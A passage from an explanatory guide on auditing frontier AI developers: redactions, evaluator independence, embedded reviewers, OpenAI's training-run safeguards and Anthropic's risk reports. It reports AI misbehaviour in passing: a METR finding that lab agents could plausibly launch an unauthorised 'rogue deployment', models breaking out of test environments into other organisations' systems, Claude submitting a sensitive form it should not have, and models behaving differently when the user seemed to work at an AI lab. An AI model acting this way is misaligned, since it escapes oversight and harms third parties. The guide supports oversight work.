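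That table lists the missing evidence, but readers cannot weigh that evidence for themselves. This limitation is serious because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Another team with the same access might reasonably have published a different figure.

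The public and private versions of a report can also differ in how confident they sound. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

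The two statements are compatible, but the public one hides how close the call was. METR's reviewers, who had read the private version, agree in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but think it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

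Instead of redacting material, a company can use controlled viewing, where it keeps the material and lets the reviewer read it on a monitored laptop or in a room on site. Companies already do something similar in mergers, where a "clean team" sees a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Reviewers also need their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and, for the most sensitive work, allows only the researchers directly involved to discuss an unreleased model, using a codename.

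The firm with the constructed document agent could use this approach for claim C, that approvers allowed only attachments the recipient was entitled to see. A reviewer could read March's attachments on a laptop in the firm's office and leave with only item numbers and findings. The reviewer should choose which attachments to open, as with run records. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer's reading, so for an important claim it would be worth bringing in a second reviewer on the same terms.

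If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company (an "adverse inference"). Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence usually qualify their opinion or decline to give one. This milder response seems right when a company may have an honest reason for secrecy, if the auditor states plainly which claim lacks support.

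### Who pays and who chooses

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Donations fund the organisation. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

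Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, and that auditors should avoid relying heavily on one client and keep auditing separate from consulting. Other fields typically limit revenue from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's business without much harm, but Faculty, the specialist unit that will lead the work, may depend on it more. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

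Even with a fixed fee, a reviewer chosen by the company may lean towards reassuring findings because it wants to be invited back. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and handle their funding. If an evaluator relies on donations, donors with strong views could push it towards alarming findings. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophes from AI.

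### Who can change or block a report

METR tried to give companies less control in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval.

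It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But the agents could not have made it highly robust against security measures.

METR describes several weaknesses in the process. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers have good reason to take the overall finding seriously,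 but a lack of criticism of one company does not show that METR found nothing to criticise.

Anthropic's terms have changed since then. It could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), as it could METR's May review of its automated research argument. It did not veto the paper or redact anything in it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal risk report and had agreed to the job before the new arrangements.

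*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) gives the details in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

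These terms are much better than a veto. But even narrow categories may cover a lot of the evidence on some questions, since an outsider can hardly judge how a model improved without knowing how the developer built it.

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* and, in June 2026, worked with METR on an evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

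### Reviewers with a desk at the company

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Critics worry that the reviewers will come to identify with the people they review. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

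Reviewers need this contact, though, as Chiodo's own point about documents implies. Rotating the reviewers who work inside the company would help, as would having colleagues who have never worked there check their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before auditors can join the company or its staff can become auditors. The comparison with banks is also weak because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR can only publish.

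Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the right to redact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The best safeguard is METR's freedom to object in public, because Anthropic would lose some credibility if METR objected to an unjustified redaction. That safeguard works only if METR is willing to risk its relationship with the company, and METR admits that such relationships influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

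Working inside the company may affect a reviewer's test results. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. An embedded reviewer should therefore run some tests posing as an ordinary customer.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic objection that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. She wants the evidence to be public so that people can develop standards without relying on somebody's private judgement. Anthropic replies that some of its information would help malicious actors or is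 commercially sensitive. Both points are reasonable, but Cotra's is especially strong for questions like the pace of research at Anthropic, where experts with full access were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

### Do companies act on the findings?

An independent and thorough review can still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. It classed 211 of these as possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

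A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. The 86% could therefore include problems that companies fixed quietly. Anthropic, for instance, revised its risk reports after reading METR's drafts, although correcting a report is easier than changing a model.

However, customers cannot tell whether a developer has quietly fixed a problem or left it unfixed. The researchers suggest borrowing formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up from fields such as food safety and transport. A developer could voluntarily adopt a simple version by publishing a dated reply to each serious finding and letting the reviewer test the fix. If the developer disagrees with a finding, it could publish its reasons for the next reviewer to check.

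## Preparing for an audit and keeping the case current

A developer needs the relevant records to answer a reviewer's findings properly. It is audit-ready if it can answer a reviewer's request within a set time, such as five working days, from records made when the events happened.

### Readiness, compliance and documents

A firm can comply with a rule and still be unable to prove it. Suppose a reviewer asks the firm in the constructed document-agent example who approved a certain email on 12 March. An employee may have approved it properly, but if the authorization server deletes its log after 30 days, the record may be gone. A firm can also be ready for an audit on a point where it did not comply. This firm can quickly show that the press email of 6 March had no grant.

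A firm can have many documents and still not be ready for an audit. It cannot answer the question about 12 March with policy P-7, some training slides and a certificate. A statement the approver writes in June is weak evidence, because it relies on memory and the approver knows by then which answer the firm needs.

Requests for information can be hard to answer fully. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, led a demand for information on 10 August, and Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which period, models and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered,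 and whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

A company with a good index of its runs could probably answer the first question in an afternoon. The second is much harder, because the company would have to show that its list of runs is complete and that its search would have found any other incident. Anthropic may have had some of the answers and chosen not to share them, but an outsider cannot tell whether it withheld them or didn't have them. A firm that declines a request should therefore say so and explain why.

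A firm can test its readiness with a drill. Someone outside the team picks ten events at random from an independent record, asks for the full history of each, and times how long the team takes to answer.

### Seven steps, in order

1. Agree the scope and decision rules. The firm and the reviewer write down the claims, the period, the records that will settle each claim, and how long the firm has to answer a request. They do this before anyone reads the records.
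2. Freeze the versions. The firm saves copies of the claims, policies, settings, test code and logs, and suspends any routine deletion of them. The system can keep changing, as long as the firm lists every change since the freeze.
3. Give each claim an owner. This is a named person who knows where the evidence is and what it leaves out, and who has the authority to withdraw the claim. A committee is a poor owner because each member can assume that another one is checking.
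4. Run an internal challenge. People who did not write the case look for defeaters, and the firm records the ones it cannot answer.
5. Have someone outside the team recompute a sample of the scores, using only the evidence pack. If they have to ask the analyst for a missing file, the reviewer will too.
6. Log requests and answers. The log shows who asked for what and when, which item the firm supplied, and why it refused anything.
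7. Correct errors openly. The firm keeps the wrong version, dates the correction, lists the claims it affects and tells anyone who relied on them.

A firm will be most tempted to skip the last step, because an undisclosed correction makes the pack look better. But a reviewer who later finds two unexplained versions of a file will have good reason to distrust the rest of the pack.

In the constructed case, the firm and the reviewer agree on 30 March that the audit will cover claims A to D for that month and that the firm will have five working days to answer each request. On 1 April the IT department copies the logs and suspends their deletion. The head of IT owns claims A and B, the compliance officer owns C, and a senior lawyer owns D. During the internal challenge, a colleague from accounts asks whether the agent can save files in a folder that clients can open. Nobody had checked, but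 the permissions file shows that it can't. An accountant recounts the wrong-recipient tests and notices the 11 dropped runs, so the firm adds them to its list of exclusions. When the reviewer asks for the grant that covers the press email, the head of IT replies the same day that there isn't one and withdraws claim B. The firm records the withdrawal in the pack and does not replace B with a new claim written to exclude press addresses.

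### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has proposed similar checks for training new models. In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for how well it does on tasks.) The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run. A Chinese news summary by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main checks:

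- Someone other than the case's authors writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
- The company stores transcripts from training, tests and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
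- Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The guidelines would also hold senior leaders to account for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Under the guidelines, there should also be a way to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. A reviewer would want a record of these uses because a misaligned grader could have distorted the scores of every model it graded.

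The automatic pause is probably the most valuable check, because the run stops if people do nothing. A colleague who wants the run to go ahead may write a mild dissent report, so it would be better to choose someone from another team to write it. The vetoes have a similar weakness, since all the reviewers work for OpenAI and some are also responsible for its research progress.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into effect in September. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that publication, adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. For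 research jobs, the company can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An outside reviewer could check the 35-second halt time by choosing several jobs at random, ordering them halted without warning, and timing each halt. Checking the dissent reports would take longer, because the reviewer would need a list of all the runs, the dissent report for each one, and a record of what the training team changed in response. If the team had changed nothing in response to the reports for a year, the reviewer would have to read them to find out whether the runs were sound or the dissenters were too gentle.

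### Validity conditions and triggers

A validity condition is a stated fact that must stay true for the case to hold. Many concern things the firm does not control. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then argue that the system is safe under particular environmental conditions. If the document agent's firm treats the model vendor as part of the environment, "the vendor has not changed the model" becomes a validity condition.

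A trigger is an event that makes the firm check whether its conditions still hold. A condition is of little use if no one would notice it had failed, so the table gives a way to notice each trigger in the constructed case.

| Trigger | Example | How the firm would notice | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The vendor replaces the model | The model version in the run records changes | The wrong-recipient tests |
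| New tool | Somebody lets the agent post in a chat service | A nightly comparison of its permissions | Claim A, that the agent could send data only through the mail gateway |
| New use | Staff ask it to answer journalists | A monthly sample of requests | The test tasks, and probably the policy |
| Incident | An email goes out without a grant | A daily comparison of the gateway and grant logs | The claim about approvals, after a search for similar emails |
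| Failed assumption | A contractor joins an internal mailing list | An alert when an outside address joins a list | The step from the smaller claims to the top claim |

Someone still has to judge which changes matter. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework requires an update if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. "Materially" is vague, so a busy team can decide that a change was too small to count. The firm could set some rules in advance, such as rerunning the tests for every new model version, even if the vendor calls it a minor update.

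Expiry dates help with changes that nobody notices. Arvidsson (2026), in *What Happens to the No?*, cites aviation's minimum equipment list, which sets out when an aircraft may fly with a piece of equipment out of order. Under the list, people must write down the conditions, a named owner and a real expiry date. Arvidsson complains that most organisations accept risks in hallway conversations and comment threads, then have to reconstruct from memory who knew what. The managing partner at the document agent's firm accepted one remaining risk until 30 June. If nobody renews that decision, the claim that depends on it should lapse on 1 July.

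The firm also has to decide what happens to the system when a condition fails. It could switch the agent off, limit it to internal emails, or keep it running while a named person accepts the risk for a few days. The firm should make this choice in advance, because a team with a deadline is likely to choose whatever interrupts its work least.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A case can be out of date on the day it is published. Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, but the report covers only the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A 186-page report needs a cut-off date, but relevant events can occur between that date and publication. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. This led Anthropic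 to review its own tests, and it announced three incidents on 30 July.

As thezvi notes, Anthropic took recent cybersecurity incidents into account when it raised its misalignment rating, even though they came after its cut-off. This was sensible, because the rating would otherwise have ignored widely reported evidence. Any case with a cut-off should include a short list of important later events and the claims they affect.

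An outside review adds more delay. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of one section on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off. A reader who found the review that week might have taken it as a verdict on Anthropic's current models. To keep readers informed in the meantime, Anthropic also publishes standalone reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for example, covers less serious cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Such reports are most useful if they specify which ratings in the latest risk report might need to change.

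The August report also revealed that an earlier case had rested on a false assumption. For eleven months, the classifiers that screen for help with biological weapons had not covered exchanges with Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic had not noticed this when it published its February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says the discovery led the company to change an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks. Thezvi reports that the rating rose from "very low" to "low".

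Testing how well the classifiers work would not have revealed the gap, because a classifier can be very accurate on the exchanges it screens even if others never reach it. The validity condition was about coverage, so to monitor it a company needs two counts from separate systems, one of all exchanges and one of those the classifiers screened. Comparing the counts daily would probably have exposed such a large difference within days.

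Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap and revising the old rating, since it could have corrected the problem quietly. But by then people had relied on the February rating for about six months. A dated correction attached to the February report would protect anyone who finds that report first.

### Collecting evidence automatically

Comparing two counts every day is best done by software. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that document-based, point-in-time audits cannot keep up with AI agents. They want AI assurance to copy cybersecurity, where companies continuously monitor their "posture", meaning whether their controls are adequate, effective and sustainable.

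One framework links each regulation to a claim, a policy, a control and the evidence that the control works. Software converts evidence from different tools into passes and failures, then combines these into results for each claim, each system and the whole organisation. If a control fails, the claim that depends on it fails too. A worked example applies the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

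They also built a scale for rating how ready a framework is for this kind of monitoring. They assessed thirteen existing frameworks with it and concluded that these still relied on documents and lacked automation and continuous monitoring. Their own framework reached Level 4, which they call "posture-ready". This is unsurprising, because they also designed the scale, and it rewards the features they set out to build. The level describes a framework's design, so a company that adopts a Level 4 framework could still collect poor evidence with it.

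For the document agent, automation would help with the claim about approvals. A nightly comparison of the gateway and grant logs would have flagged the press email by 7 March, weeks before anyone prepared for an audit. Automation would help much less with the claim that the text of the emails disclosed nothing, because people still have to read them to check. If the firm's dashboard covers only automated checks, managers may see every check passing and forget that nobody has read the emails since April.

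### When readiness becomes paperwork

Critics of safety cases would expect much of this work to turn into form-filling. The Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the aircraft's loss, found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. A team like that could produce any document within five working days without knowing that fuel could reach a hot pipe.

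Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. She argued that they should try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Her point also applies to audit preparation, because a firm that collects evidence for each of its claims may never look for evidence against them.

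The problem also occurs outside safety cases. Aerossurance's *Culpable Culture of Compliance?* (2016) discusses an official Australian report on a ship's bosun who climbed down a ladder to fish during his lunch break and fell into the sea. The investigators asked whether blindly valuing compliance can create a culture that undermines safety. This is a single accident, but office staff could similarly approve every email in the required system without opening the attachments.

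Good preparation creates little paperwork when software makes the records while people work. Someone still has to read those records, though. Anthropic already had transcripts of its three incidents, but didn't find the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Without the transcripts, it might never have known about the incidents.

Another reply to Leveson's criticism is to pay somebody to argue the other side, as in OpenAI's dissent report. This answers the criticism more directly than any of the other steps if the dissenter has enough time and access and the training team has to do more than write a polite response. But the dissenter usually starts from the existing case and may overlook the same hazards its authors did. Having the dissenter write down how the system could cause harm before reading the case would help.

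Preparation makes hard questions easier to answer, but it helps only if a reviewer asks them. A demanding reviewer might have exposed the Nimrod case. Anyone who asked how the team had closed each hazard would soon have found that many were still open. But Haddon-Cave found that the project's independent adviser had failed to read the manufacturer's reports.

A firm can get some idea of which kind of readiness it has by listing what its preparation changed, such as a permission it removed, a test it added or a claim it withdrew. If only the documents have changed after a year, the firm should bring in a different challenger before it pays for another audit.
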